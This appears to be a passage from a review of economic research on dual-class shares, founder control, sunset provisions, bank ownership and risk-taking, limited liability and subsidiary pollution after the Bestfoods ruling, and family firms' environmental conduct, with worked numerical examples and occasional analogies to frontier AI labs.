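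The most likely cause is a structure called an Up-C. The listed company owns part of a partnership that runs the business, and the earlier owners hold the rest of the partnership directly, usually for tax reasons. Those owners often receive stock that carries votes but no share of profits, so that their votes match their stake in the business. An Up-C can therefore have two classes of stock without a wedge between votes and ownership. Ritter counts any company with two or more classes, while Adams and Ferreira leave Up-Cs out. Ervine (2026) reports that 27% of a surveyed group of companies with private-equity backers used an Up-C when they went public. If eight of Ritter's 90 companies were Up-Cs, removing them would leave 29 of 82 companies with two or more classes, or 35%.

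The 10% starting figure is less precise. It is Adams and Ferreira's average for 2000–2012, while Ritter's share for 2000 alone is 6.6%. Single years also vary widely, and Ritter's share was only 22.2% in 2024. Pooling his counts over five-year periods gives 8.3% for 2000–2004 and 31.5% for 2021–2025, so the share has nearly quadrupled.

Much of the growth in dual-class listings came from venture-backed technology companies, the listed companies that most resemble frontier labs. In Adams and Ferreira's data, 5.3% of these companies' listings were dual-class in 2000–2012 and 38.8% in 2013–2025. Among all technology companies, 61% of dual-class companies had a founder as CEO when they went public, compared with 43% of single-class companies.

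Many of the controllers in 1990s studies of dual-class companies were not founders. Adams and Ferreira cite a 2022 study by Field and Lowry, which found that only about a third of dual-class companies that went public from 1988 to 2017 were founder firms. Another 22% were subsidiaries whose parent companies took them public but kept the high-vote stock.

### What the wedge costs shareholders

The best-known estimates of how unequal voting rights affect firm value use data from 1995 to 2003, and Adams and Ferreira review them. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010) compiled the first full list of US dual-class firms, whose insiders held on average about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights. They found that Tobin's Q, a measure of firm value, was lower where insiders had more votes and higher where they had more cash-flow rights.

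To deal with selection, Gompers and his co-authors used traits from the time of listing as instruments, such as whether the company was named after a person. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this works, because such a name suggests a founder or family is involved, and founders and families affect value directly. With the instruments, the link between votes and value almost vanished, while the link between cash-flow rights and value mostly survived, though the instruments were statistically weak. The study is therefore stronger evidence that value rises with the controller's financial stake than that it falls with extra votes.

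Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) looked at how controllers might waste money. They studied 503 of these firms and ranked them by the ratio of insiders' votes to insiders' cash-flow rights. Where the ratio was higher:

- An extra dollar of cash inside the company was worth less to outside shareholders.
- The CEO's pay was higher.
- Share prices reacted worse to acquisitions, and companies were less likely to drop deals that investors disliked.
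- Large capital projects added less value.

The results also held when the researchers compared dual-class firms with similar single-class ones. But they did not try to correct for founders choosing their own share structure, because they thought no credible instrument existed.

Another problem is that the ratio can rise for two different reasons. Insiders with 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights have a ratio of 1.5. The ratio rises to 2 if they raise their votes to 80%, or if they keep the same votes and sell down to 30% of the cash-flow rights. In the second case their power is unchanged, but they bear less of the cost of a bad acquisition. Adams and Ferreira point out that the study never separates these two changes, so small stakes may explain its results better than large voting power does.

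As Jensen and Meckling predicted, investors seem to allow for these costs when they buy. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) found that dual-class companies listing in the 1990s sold their shares at lower prices relative to earnings than other companies did, and that their later returns were not abnormally low. In Ritter's figures for 1980–2024, dual-class shares returned an average of 29.5% over the three years after listing, compared with 18.0% for single-class shares, although both trailed the market.

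Good returns do not show that extra votes are harmless. Suppose a company would be worth $100 million under a careful manager, and investors expect its controller to waste $10 million. They pay $90 million and earn an ordinary return, but the waste still happens. Unusually high returns mean either that the company did better than buyers expected or that buyers demanded a discount for the risk of mistreatment. Anderson, Ottolenghi, Reeb and Savor favour the discount explanation in a 2023 working paper. In their sample, a founding family held the high-vote stock in 89% of dual-class firms. Low-vote shareholders in those firms earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than shareholders in single-class companies without a controlling family.

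They found no such premium in non-family dual-class firms, so a comparison that ignores who holds the votes may attribute the family's effect to the share structure. Reeb, one of the four, argues in *The Wrong Comparison* that the case for restricting dual-class shares depends on which comparison group researchers choose.

### Does a change in votes change the risk?

Few studies of dual-class firms measure volatility. One exception, a 2012 paper by Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka that Adams and Ferreira describe, covers 142 listed US companies that replaced one class of shares with two between 1978 and 1998. Before the change, the dominant shareholders, often founding families, held 47% of the stock on average. Over the next three years, insiders' economic stake fell by five percentage points and their share of the votes rose by thirteen.

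In companies where insiders sold at least 2% of the equity, earnings volatility and the share price's sensitivity to the market rose from below the industry norm to match it. Capital spending and profitability also increased.

This fits the evidence on undiversified European owners. Selling shares normally loosens a family's control, but a family with high-vote stock can sell shares to diversify and still stay in charge, so it becomes less cautious. But the families chose when to make the change, and one that already planned to expand would have wanted both the cash and the votes. The study also covers established family companies, whose risk rose only to an ordinary level, so it gives little guidance on a founder who was bold to begin with.

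### Patents

Selection is a particular problem for studies of innovation because founders may demand extra votes when they have promising research. Baran, Forst and Via tried to deal with this by pairing dual-class companies with single-class ones that had been about as likely to choose a dual-class structure. They also matched the companies on patents pending at listing and patents filed just afterwards. They summarise the study in *How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

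Dual-class firms went on to produce more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often, but only among companies that were short of funding. This supports the DeAngelos' 1985 argument that a private company that needs money to continue its research can issue low-vote stock without giving outsiders control of the research. The gain lasted only about five years after listing, and dual-class firms still had lower valuations on average.

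Matching on the patent pipeline is better than matching on size and industry alone, but it can't detect unfiled ideas, so it could pair a founder who had such an idea with one who didn't.

Cao, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *The innovation effect of dual-class shares*, studied patent citations at 362 dual-class firms from 1976 to 2006. The link between dual-class shares and more citations was significant in high-tech sectors, in industries where innovation is hard, and in firms that faced a takeover threat or relied heavily on outside equity. They conclude that the shares cause better innovation by letting managers take a long view. This pattern would fit the idea that protecting managers matters. However, founders of such firms also have the most reason to insist on extra votes when their research looks promising, so comparing types of firm does not remove the selection problem. The data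 end years before dual-class shares became common among technology companies.

### Why founder control may help a young company and hurt a mature one

Average comparisons don't show how dual-class firms change as they age. In data from 1971–2015, Kim and Michaely found that dual-class firms were worth about 9% more than comparable single-class firms when they were less than 12 years past listing. As they matured, their valuations fell by about 10% more than those of single-class firms, and their profit margins and labour productivity also fell behind.

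Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) found a similar pattern in 563 pairs of companies that listed between 1980 and 2019, according to Adams and Ferreira. At the end of the listing year, average Q was 3.20 for dual-class firms and 2.81 for the companies they were paired with. The premium lasted through the sixth year and became a discount of about 0.2 from the seventh. *Dual-class firms have higher market valuations near time of IPO* (Roddel, 2018) describes the first version of the study, in which the premium also disappeared after about six years.

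Only companies with founder-managers under 49 had the early premium, which fits the fall in share prices when younger founders died. The later discount was mostly in companies where the wedge had widened. On average, insiders' stakes fell from 44% to 34% over eight years, while the wedge grew from 15 to 23 percentage points.

Part of this has a simpler explanation. A company that investors are eager to buy gets a high price and can also dictate its share structure. Its valuation is then likely to fall towards the average whether or not its shares carry equal votes.

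Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, which replaces the 2019 paper by Kim and Michaely, tried to separate these explanations. In their model, a founder decides at the outset how much effort to put into work that is useful only to this company. With one vote per share, shareholders can dismiss the founder once the work is done, and a founder who foresees this makes less effort. Extra votes remove that threat, but they also let the founder divert some of the company's cash to private purposes. The fraction diverted grows as the founder becomes more entrenched, reaching φ(1 − e^(−τt)) after t years, where φ is the maximum fraction and τ is the speed of entrenchment.

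For example, suppose extra votes raise effort enough to increase cash flow by 20%, φ is 20% and τ is 0.1. Suppose also that investors discount future cash at a rate 10 points above its growth rate. The value of the dual-class company, relative to an otherwise identical single-class one, is:

1.2 × [1 − 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × e^(−0.1t))]

| Years since listing | Cash flow diverted in that year | Value compared with the single-class company |
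|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 8% higher |
| 5 | 7.9% | 3.3% higher |
| 11 | 13.3% | Equal |
| 20 | 17.3% | 2.4% lower |
| Long run | 20% | 4% lower |

In year 11, shareholders still receive about 4% more cash than they would from the single-class company, but the premium has already gone because the share price also reflects the diversion they expect in later years.

Kim and Michaely note that when a company is young, outsiders know the least about its projects and its prospects depend most on what the founder knows. Adams and Ferreira describe a 2012 model by Chemmanur and Jiao in which a founder can choose a valuable project that looks disappointing at first. With equal votes, the founder could lose control because of the early results, and so may choose something safer and quicker. Extra votes let a talented founder wait, but they also let an untalented one shirk. Most of these advantages shrink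 as investors learn about the business, but the founder keeps the extra votes.

### Companies that switched

To test the model, Kim and colleagues followed 186 US companies that moved from one class of stock to two between 1971 and 2022, and 224 that merged two classes into one (a unification). They compared each group with companies that kept their structure. Before companies adopted dual-class shares, their Q had moved in parallel with that of the comparison group. In the year of the switch, it rose by 0.21 relative to the others. It stayed higher for about five years, and the gap had almost disappeared by the tenth. Unifications had roughly the reverse effect, with a fall in Q that later faded.

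Share prices followed a similar pattern. They rose by 2.9% on average when a young company announced that it would adopt dual-class shares, and fell by about 0.6% when a mature one did. The 2019 version reported a rise of 3.5% and a fall of 1.2%.

In the 2026 paper, patent citations increased after companies adopted dual-class shares and stayed higher, mainly because companies without cited patents began to produce some. This conflicts with Kim and Michaely's earlier finding that dual-class firms became less innovative with age, and with the five-year limit in Baran, Forst and Via's results. Part of the conflict may come from a widely used patent database that drops patents matching more than one traded security, and so is missing a disproportionate number of dual-class firms. The 2026 paper filled this gap from a second source. The studies also cover different companies, since one follows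 firms that switched after listing and another follows firms from the day they listed.

In the model, selection alone could produce a fading premium only if the founders who chose extra votes became entrenched more slowly. Such founders would also make less effort and divert less from the company. The data suggest the opposite. Patenting rose after the switch. Among companies with weak sales, mature dual-class firms also adjusted investment to their opportunities less than single-class firms did, which Kim and colleagues interpret as reluctance to cut back. Young dual-class firms showed no such difference.

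The check accounts only for the factors in the model. A founder who privately expects a breakthrough has good reason to secure extra votes first, and neither Q nor past patents would reveal that expectation. The parallel trends make it unlikely that founders were reacting to recent success, but they don't rule out that founders were acting on success they expected.

The assumption that private benefits grow with age rests partly on 114 companies whose two share classes both traded. The price premium for high-vote stock was 9.6 percentage points higher in the oldest quarter of these companies than in the youngest. Adams and Ferreira question this evidence, citing a 2026 theory by Levit, Malenko and Maug. In that theory, the premium reflects how likely one more vote is to change an outcome, so it may rise over the years simply because insiders sell shares and control becomes easier to contest.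 Levit also co-wrote the dynamic trade-off paper.

### When the rules changed

Founders do not choose a stock exchange's rules, so studying changes in those rules avoids some of these problems. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a policy of one share, one vote from 1926 until 1986, while the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq allowed dual-class shares. During the 1980s the exchanges, and eventually the Securities and Exchange Commission, took actions that made it easier or harder for listed companies to adopt dual-class shares.

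In *Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation*, a 2021 working paper that the *Financial Review* published in 2025, Lel, Netter and colleagues found that share prices across the market fell on average after events that made adoption of dual-class shares more likely, and rose after events that made it less likely. Investors therefore seem to have distrusted the option. But the responses varied across companies in a way that suggests investors viewed dual-class shares favourably in research-intensive and well-governed firms. The researchers also found that banning the shares reduced research output, company value and profitability in the long run.

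They conclude that dual-class shares increase valuations and help innovation. That conclusion rests on the long-run results, because the immediate price reactions point the other way on average. The price reactions are also a limited natural experiment. A rule change affects many companies on the same day, along with any other news, so a few events provide much less information than thousands of share prices might suggest. Researchers can compare firms that the rule affected more with firms it affected less, but they have no group unaffected by the news. The rules also concerned companies that were already listed, at a time when many feared hostile takeovers. Since 1994, US exchanges have let companies go public with unequal votes but have barred listed companies from reducing existing shareholders' voting rights. A founder who lists today with ten votes per share is in a different position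 from a manager in 1985 trying to avoid a takeover.

Kim and colleagues used the difference between exchanges more directly. They matched 22 companies that adopted dual-class shares on the American Stock Exchange or Nasdaq between 1980 and September 1986 with similar companies on the NYSE, which did not allow them to do so. Q was about 0.28 higher at the adopters five to eleven quarters later. The comparison removes only part of the selection problem, because the adopters all wanted dual-class shares and many of the NYSE companies might not have adopted them even if allowed. The sample is also small.

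Belgium went further, and its parliament banned dual-class shares in 1934. A 2025 study by Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof, which Adams and Ferreira review, looks at the 1930s, when dual-class companies had accounted for half the value of the Belgian stock market. Before the ban, the exchange tried to shame these companies by printing one asterisk beside those that had issued such shares from the start and two beside those that had added them later. Share prices of the companies with two asterisks fell sharply when the asterisks appeared and rose at the ban. Share prices of the companies with one asterisk did not react to the asterisks and fell slightly at the ban.

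Investors apparently worried about insiders who took extra votes after outsiders had bought in, and much less about founders whose terms were clear from the start. That fits Jensen and Meckling's account, because only outsiders in the first case had paid full price. Adams and Ferreira caution that the study does not allow for share prices moving together, and that early and late adopters may not match young and mature firms elsewhere.

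### Should the extra votes expire?

The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel have argued since 2017 that dual-class shares should not last forever. They argue that a founder's special knowledge may be valuable at listing but out of date 20 years later, and that controllers can sell most of their shares and still keep control. Adams and Ferreira note that in 2026 Bebchuk and Kastiel also warned that the danger grows as the law relaxes its constraints on controllers.

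Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, describe the critics' typical case as a controller who sells down from 51% to 25%. If this person would get $50 million of private value from a project that hurts the company, they would accept a loss to the company of up to $98 million with a 51% stake, $200 million with 25%, and $500 million with 10%.

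Sonnenfeld and Tian reply that a controller solves the old problem of widely held firms, in which nobody has enough votes to restrain a hired manager who owns no stock. This is a fair defence of a controller who supervises someone else, but it is much weaker when the controller is also the chief executive, because nobody else has the votes to restrain them.

Controllers rarely give up extra votes voluntarily. Of the 373 dual-class companies in Kim and Michaely's data that listed between 1994 and 2015, only 56 had moved to a single class. About two-thirds of dual-class firms had sunset provisions, which end the extra votes when a specified event occurs, but most of these took effect only if insiders chose to transfer their shares or sell enough of them. Only 6.4% of firms had a time limit, such as the seven years that Yelp set when it listed in 2012. Kim and Michaely recommend time limits,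 or a regular vote by low-vote shareholders on whether to keep the structure. Cremers and his co-authors also favour time limits, of at least seven years.

The 2026 version of the research gives more reason to doubt time limits on extra votes. If extra votes motivate founders by protecting their future private benefits, a time limit reduces that motivation from the first day. Kim and colleagues found that unification lowered the valuations of companies without sunset provisions but had no visible effect on companies that had them. They infer that founders with a time limit had made less effort, so there was less to lose. Alternatively, investors may have already known the votes were likely to end, so the price had adjusted years earlier.

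In the table's example, expected diversion reduces the company's value at listing by 10% if there is no time limit. If shareholders could dismiss the founder after seven years, and did, diversion would reduce it by about 2.5%. Shareholders would be better off with the limit as long as the founder's extra effort still raised cash flow by at least 11%, down from 20% without the limit. The disagreement depends on how much effort founders withdraw when they face a deadline, which nobody has measured.

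*Riding off into the Sunset*, a study of recent US listings, finds that dual-class companies with sunset provisions outperformed both single-class companies and dual-class companies without such provisions, especially where the extra votes ended if the founder became incapacitated. Such a clause barely changes the incentives of a healthy founder. The study used founders' cultural traits and the choice of Silicon Valley law firms as instruments. The law-firm instrument is doubtful because the most promising start-ups may attract the most sought-after lawyers.

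Adams and Ferreira think the evidence is too weak to show whether dual-class shares add or destroy value. They also doubt that the shares keep founders in their jobs. Among founder-CEOs whose departure they could observe, the average time from listing to replacement was 5.4 years at single-class companies and 5.1 at dual-class ones. *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms* (Aran, Broughman and Pollman, 2025) found a longer median tenure at dual-class companies, 5.6 years against 4.4, but entirely because single-class companies were acquired twice as often (32% against 16%). Apart from acquisitions, CEOs left at about the same rate at both kinds of company, and poor performance was about as likely to be the reason.

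These results are evidence against the idea that extra votes protect a failing CEO from dismissal. They are less informative about control, because a founder can hand the top job to someone else and keep the votes. If dual-class companies sell themselves half as often as other companies, one reason may be that their controllers refuse good offers, which is also a form of entrenchment.

Adams and Ferreira present a theory, which Ferreira developed with Ornelas and Turner, that unequal votes make a company easier to sell. An owner who must sell control together with 40% of the profits has to agree with the buyer on what those profits are worth, but the owner knows more about their value and may hold out for too high a price. If control comes with only 10% of the profits, they have less to disagree about. In Bauguess and co-authors' sample, buyers acquired about half of the companies by 2004,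 the same rate as for similar single-class firms. Neither this result nor the lower acquisition rate in the venture-backed sample suggests that dual-class companies are easier to buy in practice.

Their other objection is that researchers have concentrated on founders' desire to keep their jobs and neglected their visions, meaning strong convictions about what the company should do. In one theory they cite, employees work harder to acquire skills that suit a single strategy if they trust the CEO not to abandon it. In another, a visionary CEO attracts people who share the vision. Extra votes make the CEO's commitment more credible in both cases, because investors cannot force a change of plan. A founder might then have a large effect on the company without staying unusually long, which would fit the extreme results at companies with powerful CEOs. Adams and Ferreira accept that any arrangement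 protecting founders from investors will also protect those whose visions are wrong.

Researchers have barely tested this idea. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Grinapell used media coverage of founders before listing as a measure of vision, and found that it strongly predicted dual-class shares among technology companies. But coverage also measures fame, and famous founders can demand better terms from investors even if their ideas are poor. A 2022 study by Aggarwal, Eldar and co-authors, which Adams and Ferreira discuss, supports this bargaining explanation. It found that founders were more likely to keep control when private investors had more money to spend, while control by parent companies showed no such pattern.

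## Banks and polluting subsidiaries whose owners do not bear the full loss

Investors who buy low-vote shares can pay less to allow for how the controller might behave. Depositors with government insurance have little reason to monitor their bank, and people who live near a factory never negotiate a price with its owner for the risk they bear. When outsiders like these bear part of the loss, limited liability gives owners a reason to want more risk than hired managers do.

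### How owners can gain from a bad gamble

Suppose a bank has $95 million from depositors and $5 million from its owners. A safe plan would grow its assets to $102 million. A gamble would leave it with either $115 million or $85 million, at even odds.

| $ million | Safe plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 102 | 115 | 85 | 100 |
| Depositors receive from the bank | 95 | 95 | 85 | 90 |
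| Owners receive | 7 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

On average, the gamble is worth $2 million less than the safe plan, but it leaves the owners $3 million better off. The owners gain because the depositors, or the insurer that repays them, lose $10 million if the gamble fails.

Ordinary lenders who foresaw the gamble would have to be promised $105 million to break even. That would cut the owners' average to $5 million, so the owners would do better to accept terms that ruled out gambling. Deposit insurance weakens this incentive because insured depositors get their money back either way, and a bank that gambles pays no more if the insurer charges every bank the same fee.

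The owners are also less tempted to gamble when they put in more of their own money. Each $1 million of deposits this replaces cuts their average gain from gambling by $0.5 million. With more than $11 million of equity, they would prefer the safe plan.

A hired chief executive with 0.4% of the shares would gain $12,000 on average from the gamble and have an even chance of losing the job, so they may see the choice differently. An owner with half the shares would gain $1.5 million on average, but their caution would still depend on what else they own. For example, an owner with logarithmic utility would choose the gamble only if the bank made up less than about 38% of their wealth. Faccio and colleagues' results on diversified owners don't cover banks.

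### Banks with powerful owners

Saunders, Strock and Travlos (1990), in *Ownership Structure, Deregulation, and Bank Risk Taking*, found that US banks controlled by shareholders took significantly more risk than banks controlled by managers from 1979 to 1982, a period of relative deregulation. Strict rules leave owners and managers little room to act on different preferences, much as powerful CEOs made little difference in industries where managers had little discretion. However, interest rates were also unusually high and unstable in those years, so deregulation may not be the only reason for the gap.

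*The impact of regulatory changes on the risk taking behavior* found a similar pattern among New York savings banks between 1986 and 1991. Savings banks that had issued stock borrowed more, grew faster and took more credit risk than mutuals, which have no shareholders. The study suggests that letting mutuals convert to stock ownership may have made the wave of savings-bank failures worse. But a bank that already planned to grow had more reason to convert, because selling stock raises money, so plans to grow may have led to stock ownership rather than resulted from it.

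In *Bank Governance, Regulation, and Risk Taking*, Laeven and Levine (2008) studied up to 296 of the largest listed banks in 48 countries. They counted a bank as having a large owner if someone held at least 10% of the votes in 2001. In the average country, 71% of the banks had one.

Their main measure of risk was the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a bank's return on assets would have to fall below its average before losses wiped out its equity:

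z = (average return on assets + equity as a share of assets) / standard deviation of return on assets

A higher z-score means a safer bank. A bank with equity of 7% and returns that average 1% with a standard deviation of 0.5% has a z-score of 16, and the typical bank in the sample scored about 17. When the largest owner's cash-flow rights were 28 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the score was about a third lower, or roughly 11 instead of 17.

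That estimate is probably too high. Laeven and Levine calculated most z-scores from 1996–2001, which includes the Asian financial crisis. Indonesia and Thailand had the two lowest average scores, and their banks' largest owners held on average 75% and 52% of the cash-flow rights, respectively. Leaving out each country in turn gave similar results, but would not reveal the combined influence of several crisis countries. Comparing only banks in the same country cut the effect by about half (p = 0.06). Measuring risk in 2002–2004, after they observed who owned the banks, cut it by more than half. These two checks suggest the z-score was just under a fifth lower for the same difference in ownership. The later sample lacks many banks that had failed or merged, so it may understate the effect.

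Using the average cash-flow rights at other banks in the country as an instrument doubled the original estimate. This instrument relies on differences between countries, which the within-country comparison removes, so the smaller estimates are more believable.

The study provides less evidence about founders, because the original founder still managed the bank in only 3% of cases and a descendant did in 14%. The results did not change when the researchers accounted for founders and descendants on the board. If the owners with the largest stakes had most of their wealth in the bank, one would expect the effect to weaken at those stakes. It did not, but the researchers had no data on owners' other assets.

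The wedge between votes and cash-flow rights had no significant effect on risk. That makes sense if limited liability is the motive, because owners share the gain from a gamble in proportion to their cash-flow rights. A founder with 52.6% of the votes and 10% of the profits can impose the gamble but collects only a tenth of the gain. So this result doesn't suggest that extra votes alone make a controller gamble at creditors' expense.

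### How the same rule can make one bank safer and another riskier

Governments try to limit bank risk with capital rules, which require banks to have a minimum amount of equity, and activity restrictions, which keep them out of businesses such as insurance and property. Deposit insurance is meant to prevent runs. Laeven and Levine found that the link between these policies and risk depended on who owned the bank.

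| Policy | Widely held bank | Bank whose largest owner has 50% of the cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter capital rules | Risk falls by 0.3 | Risk rises by 0.2 |
| Stricter limits on activities | No significant change | Risk rises by 0.4 |
| Deposit insurance | No significant change | Risk rises by 0.4 |

*Changes are in standard deviations of the z-score (in logarithms), for an increase of one standard deviation in each policy measure.*

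The study's estimates imply that stricter capital rules are associated with lower risk when the largest owner has less than about a third of the cash-flow rights, and with higher risk above that level. Regulators can require a bank to raise equity, but they can't necessarily make its most influential owner supply it. That owner may also choose riskier assets to make up for profit lost to the rules. In the worked example, enough equity removes the incentive to gamble. The study does not contradict this, because its index measures how strict the rules were, not how much equity each bank had.

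The link between the main owner's stake and risk also weakened where the law protected small shareholders well, and it was not significant in the countries with the strongest protection. Laeven and Levine argue that small shareholders there have enough power to make managers pursue shareholders' interests, so a large owner adds little. If that is right, better investor protection does not make a bank safer for its depositors, because small shareholders also gain when the bank takes more risk.

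The results on policy are less secure than the basic link between ownership and risk. Policies vary by country, and the comparison covers only 40 countries. Some of these may have tightened their rules because a few owners were running fragile banks. The researchers tried to address this by using each country's legal tradition and religious composition as instruments, but these could affect banks in many ways other than through regulation. They call their findings on ownership and risk initial and descriptive.

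### Bank chief executives in the 2007–08 crisis

After the crisis, many critics blamed bankers' pay for not depending enough on long-term results. If they were right, banks whose CEOs had more to lose should have done better. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) tested this on 95 US banks and other lenders. They measured how many dollars each CEO's shares and options at the end of 2006 would gain or lose as the share price moved.

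Banks whose CEOs had more at stake did worse, if anything. A one-standard-deviation increase in a CEO's dollar incentives was associated with share returns 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007–08 and return on equity 10.5 points lower in 2008. Banks that paid larger cash bonuses or more in options did not do worse. The pattern was the same among the 54 banks that received government rescue money.

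One interpretation is that these CEOs did what shareholders wanted and took risks whose worst losses would fall partly on lenders and taxpayers. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think it more plausible that the CEOs expected the investments to pay off and were wrong. The median CEO's shares and options were worth more than eight times a year's pay, and CEOs did not sell off their holdings during 2007 and 2008. They also kept large numbers of options that they could already have exercised. Lee and colleagues treated this habit among founders as a sign of overconfidence, and it may be one here too.

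The worked example also somewhat supports the idea that the CEOs made a mistake, because a cautious person with most of their wealth in the bank would refuse the gamble. But looking only at share sales in 2007–08 misses the money CEOs had already taken out through bonuses and share sales during the boom. A CEO who had become rich that way could afford to lose the remaining shares.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) still favour paying bankers in equity that they must hold for two to four years after leaving office. They acknowledge that such pay stops working when a bank's equity is nearly worthless, as at the largest banks in 2008, because the managers have almost nothing left to lose. They conclude that banks need considerably more equity. In the worked example, reducing the owners' equity from $5 million to $1 million raises their average gain from gambling from $3 million to $5 million.

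The median CEO in the crisis study owned 0.4% of the bank, or 1.0% including options they could already exercise. The study therefore compares hired managers with one another and can't show whether a controlling owner would have done better or worse. It does weaken the case that a larger financial stake makes the person in charge more careful.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

Owners of companies other than banks can also leave others with a loss. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the general case in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof to the extent that a court could order it to pay more than it has.

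Suppose a company has $10 million of assets and a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cause $100 million of damage. Spending $200,000 a year on safety would halve that chance and prevent $500,000 of expected damage a year, so it is worth the cost to society. But the owners can lose only $10 million, so the spending reduces their expected loss by just $50,000 a year, and they will not pay for it. They would need at least $40 million at stake to recover the cost. A frontier lab would have the same incentive if it could cause more harm than the company was worth.

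This incentive doesn't require a founder or a controlling family, since limited liability protects the shareholders of widely held companies too. But controlling owners have more power to act on it. A parent company can put a dangerous activity in a separate subsidiary with few assets, choose the subsidiary's directors and approve its spending on safety.

### A court ruling that protected parent companies

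*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020 working paper, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2021) studies the effects of giving parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' liabilities. Under the US Superfund law of 1980, polluters must pay to clean up toxic sites, even after the sites have closed. The average clean-up costs $43 million, which can bankrupt a subsidiary, and the government may then try to collect from its parent.

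Until 1998, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent had to pay for a subsidiary's pollution. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or even if it could have done so. In others, the government had to show that the parent had abused the corporate form, for example through fraud. That year, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent is liable only if it abused the corporate form or operated the polluting site itself. The ruling gave more protection to parents in the first group of regions and changed little in the second, so it works as a natural experiment.

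The researchers compared plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using the government's register of toxic emissions. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. In their main tests, they compared plants with the same parent in the same year to remove the effect of differences between parents. They also accounted for changes in the use of each chemical. Ground pollution, the main concern of the Superfund law, rose by 5–9% more at plants whose parents had gained protection. A March 2018 draft by Akey and Appel put the increase at 10%.

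Nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution, so the researchers measured it as the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds. On that scale, a plant that goes from nothing to 1,000 pounds counts about as much as one that goes from 1,000 pounds to a million. The 5–9% estimate therefore does not mean 5–9% more pounds of waste, and it is much better evidence that pollution rose than of how many pounds it rose by. Plants that had already polluted the ground in 1997 released more afterward, but the evidence that other plants started to pollute it was less certain.

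Several other results support the explanation that parents were responding to the ruling:

- Plants that did not belong to a parent company showed no increase.
- Production and employment didn't change, but plants became 15–17% less likely to modify their production processes to reduce waste. The extra pollution therefore seems to have come from spending less on prevention.
- Shares in parents with more plants in the affected regions rose by about 0.8–1.5% relative to other parents' in the days around the court's hearing. They did not react to the ruling itself, perhaps because investors had already guessed the result.
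- Subsidiaries in the affected regions became about 23% more likely to have a high-risk credit score, although the average risk was only 4.3%.

Eleven regional courts set the rules, so the half a million records amount to far fewer independent comparisons. The effect remained when any one region was left out, but other changes that affected several regions at once could have influenced it. Most such changes should also have affected plants with no parent company, but those plants did not respond.

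Akey and Appel found that the increase was largest where the subsidiary or its parent was least able to pay, which is the pattern to expect if limited liability explains it.

| Comparison | Increase in weaker group | Increase in stronger group |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiaries that paid suppliers later or sooner than the median | About 0.09 | None |
| Listed parents with or without a clean-up under way | 0.249 | 0.057 |
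| Listed parents nearer to or further from financial distress | 0.378 | 0.125 |

*Increases are in the logarithm of one plus the pounds of ground pollution. The figures for listed parents come from one version of each test.*

The researchers advise caution about these comparisons because the affected and unaffected subsidiaries differed in several ways within each group. Still, the increase also depended on the subsidiary's solvency. A desire to save cash doesn't explain that, but the ruling's protection could, because it matters only if the subsidiary can't pay.

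Each parent in this study controls its subsidiary by owning at least half of the voting shares. The results show that a controller may allow more harm when the law limits its losses. But the increase in pollution was nearly three times as large at plants with listed parents as in the whole sample. Akey and Appel link this to pay, because the increase was concentrated at companies whose executives earned more when the share price became more volatile. Many large listed companies have no controlling shareholder, so the absence of one at the parent probably did little to prevent the extra pollution.

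## Pollution, tax and accounts: do controlled firms break fewer rules?

The *Bestfoods* ruling led plants to pollute more, but companies under the same law may behave differently depending on who is in charge. In US studies, family firms release less toxic pollution than other companies and are less aggressive in cutting their taxes. The evidence on accounts is mixed, and some suggests that companies run by founders or their relatives are more likely to misstate their profits.

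Much of this conduct is legal. A factory may release toxic chemicals within its permit, a company may cut its tax bill without breaking the law, and accountants make honest mistakes. Studies that count violations come closer to measuring law-breaking, but they miss the violations that nobody caught.

### Toxic emissions near home

*Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz and colleagues, 2010) compared 194 listed US companies that had to report their toxic emissions between 1998 and 2002. These heavy polluters each made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of toxic chemicals a year, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Unsoiled Reputations*. The researchers counted 101 as family firms because relatives held at least 5% of the votes. That threshold is far below control, so the results show the effect of a family's presence more than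 the effect of its power to choose the board.

Family firms performed better environmentally, especially near their plants. Berrone and colleagues attribute this to socioemotional wealth, the non-financial value a family gets from its company. Luis Gomez-Mejia, who also studied the olive mills, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that a family's image matters most where the company has many facilities in one area, because neighbours know whom to blame.

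The family's own exposure to the pollution can't explain much of the restraint. Suppose a plant could save $10 million by releasing a chemical that does $30 million of harm to a town of 10,000 people, or $3,000 each. A family of five in the town that owns 60% of the company would gain $6 million and suffer $15,000 of the harm. If the family still refuses to pollute, it must care about something else, such as its standing in the town or the risk of a penalty.

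*Firm Ownership and Pollution* (Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem, 2025) builds a theory on this kind of arithmetic. An investor whose share of the company equals their share of the population wants what is best for society. In the example, someone in the town with one ten-thousandth of the shares would gain $1,000 but suffer $3,000 of harm, so they would vote against the release. Investors with larger stakes want more pollution, so the theory predicts that a firm whose decisive shareholder has a larger stake will pollute more. In the American data, however, family firms polluted less, which suggests that families cared more about their reputations than about the money, or that they tend to own cleaner businesses.

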